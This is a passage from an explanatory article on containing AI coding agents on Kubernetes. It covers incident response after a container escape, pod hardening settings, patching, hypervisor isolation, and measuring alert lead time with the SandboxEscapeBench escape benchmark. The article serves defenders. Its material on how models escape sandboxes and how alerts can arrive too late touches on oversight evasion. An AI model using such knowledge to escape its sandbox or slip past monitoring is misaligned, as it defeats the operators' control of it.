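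2. **Isolate the node from outside.** Kubernetes network policies usually take effect in the node's own kernel, so the quarantine label is no longer reliable. The operator should use the cloud provider's firewall or a network switch, and block access to the Kubernetes API as well as the internet. Kubernetes normally starts replacing pods about five minutes after it loses contact with a node, which is another reason to suspend the task first.

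3. **Preserve the evidence.** If the node is a virtual machine, the hypervisor (the software that runs it) can copy its disk and memory without relying on the compromised kernel. On a physical machine, switching off the power loses the memory, so an investigator has to decide whether to collect it first with tools that the intruder may be able to deceive. Reconnecting the node could let Kubernetes delete the old pods, so the copy has to be complete before then.

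4. **Revoke node and cluster credentials.** These include the node's Kubernetes identity, its cloud permissions, its passwords for image registries, and every secret that any of its pods could read. A second person should start on this during step 2. The Kubernetes API server does not check lists of revoked certificates, so a stolen node certificate may work until it expires or the operator replaces the authority that signed it. Short certificate lifetimes limit this problem.

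5. **Check neighbouring workloads.** The intruder could have changed any container on the node and any data that those containers could write. Investigators should search the Kubernetes audit log for requests by the node and its pods, especially requests to create privileged pods or new access roles. They should also look for connections from the node to other machines. If these show signs of intrusion, the same sequence applies there.

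6. **Rebuild the node.** The operator should create a new node from a clean machine image and not try to repair the old one. The replacement needs a patch if the intruder used a software flaw. If the cause was a host mount, correcting the pod's configuration matters more, because the same configuration would expose the new node just as badly.

This response interrupts every workload on the node. Keeping agents on their own nodes makes it easier to act quickly, because a false alarm loses only some unfinished agent tasks. On a shared node, it might also take down a customer database, so operators will hesitate.

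### Preventing escapes

Most misconfigurations are avoidable with a few lines in the pod's definition:

```yaml
spec:
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  hostUsers: false
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 10001
    seccompProfile:
      type: RuntimeDefault
  containers:
    - name: repair-agent
      image: registry.example.com/repair-agent
      securityContext:
        privileged: false
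        allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
        capabilities:
          drop: [ALL]
```

The first setting keeps the Kubernetes access token out of the pod, and `hostUsers: false` gives the pod its own user namespace. `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` sets no_new_privs, which stops set-user-ID programs from gaining root. The last lines remove every capability. The pod also should not mount anything from the host, including the container engine's socket. If an agent has to build container images, it can send the job to a separate build service.

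According to ivision's *most important container security setting*, Docker recommends running as an ordinary user, or using a user namespace if that isn't possible, while LXC, another container system, puts user namespaces first. An agent container can usually use both, although user namespaces need a recent enough kernel, runtime and version of Kubernetes.

Kubernetes can enforce most of these choices. Its "restricted" security standard forbids privileged pods, host mounts and shared host namespaces, and requires containers to run as non-root users. Enforcing it on the `agents` namespace blocks a mistake before the container starts, whereas a Falco rule detects it just afterwards. These settings, together with leaving out the access token, should rule out all eight of the benchmark's misconfigurations.

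Patching addresses the other ten tasks, whose flaws date from 2016 to 2024. Operators should patch the kernel, the runtime and Kubernetes, then restart or replace nodes still running the old kernel. They should also update the harness. Rashidi lists two flaws in Claude Code, since patched, that took effect before a user had agreed to trust a project. One could run the project's code, and the other could leak API keys. At the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, competitors demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

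Patches can't protect against a flaw that nobody has disclosed, which is the main argument for a separate kernel. LexisNexis' *LNB News 02/02/2024* (2024) reported that in February 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on using containers securely. Marchand and colleagues summarise the NCSC's position as hypervisor isolation at a minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove unnecessary privileges. The technical reason, according to MITRE's *MID 015*, is that a kernel usually offers an attacker more points of entry than a hypervisor does.

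The payment card industry's milder guidance, quoted in *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (raesene, 2022), is to consider hypervisor isolation or a dedicated sandbox for high-risk workloads. A Kubernetes pod selects a runtime that provides this isolation with the `runtimeClassName` setting. An agent that runs code from strangers is clearly high-risk, so the NCSC's minimum is the better standard for it, even though Falco then needs to run inside the guest to record the agent's processes.

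If each agent runs in a virtual machine with its own kernel, an intruder who takes over that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor. The operator can then start by isolating and replacing one virtual machine instead of a whole node. It is uncertain how much safer this is, because SandboxEscapeBench excluded attacks on hypervisors and Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared test.

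Operators can use SandboxEscapeBench to test their own configuration, as Marchand and colleagues recommend. They should keep its nested sandbox and give it no real credentials. Adding Falco to the virtual machine would also supply the measurement that the published results lack:

warning time = time the model reads the host's file − time the alert reaches another machine

If an alert arrives before a container escape completes, the time between the two is available for a response. If the alert arrives later or not at all, only prevention could have stopped that escape.
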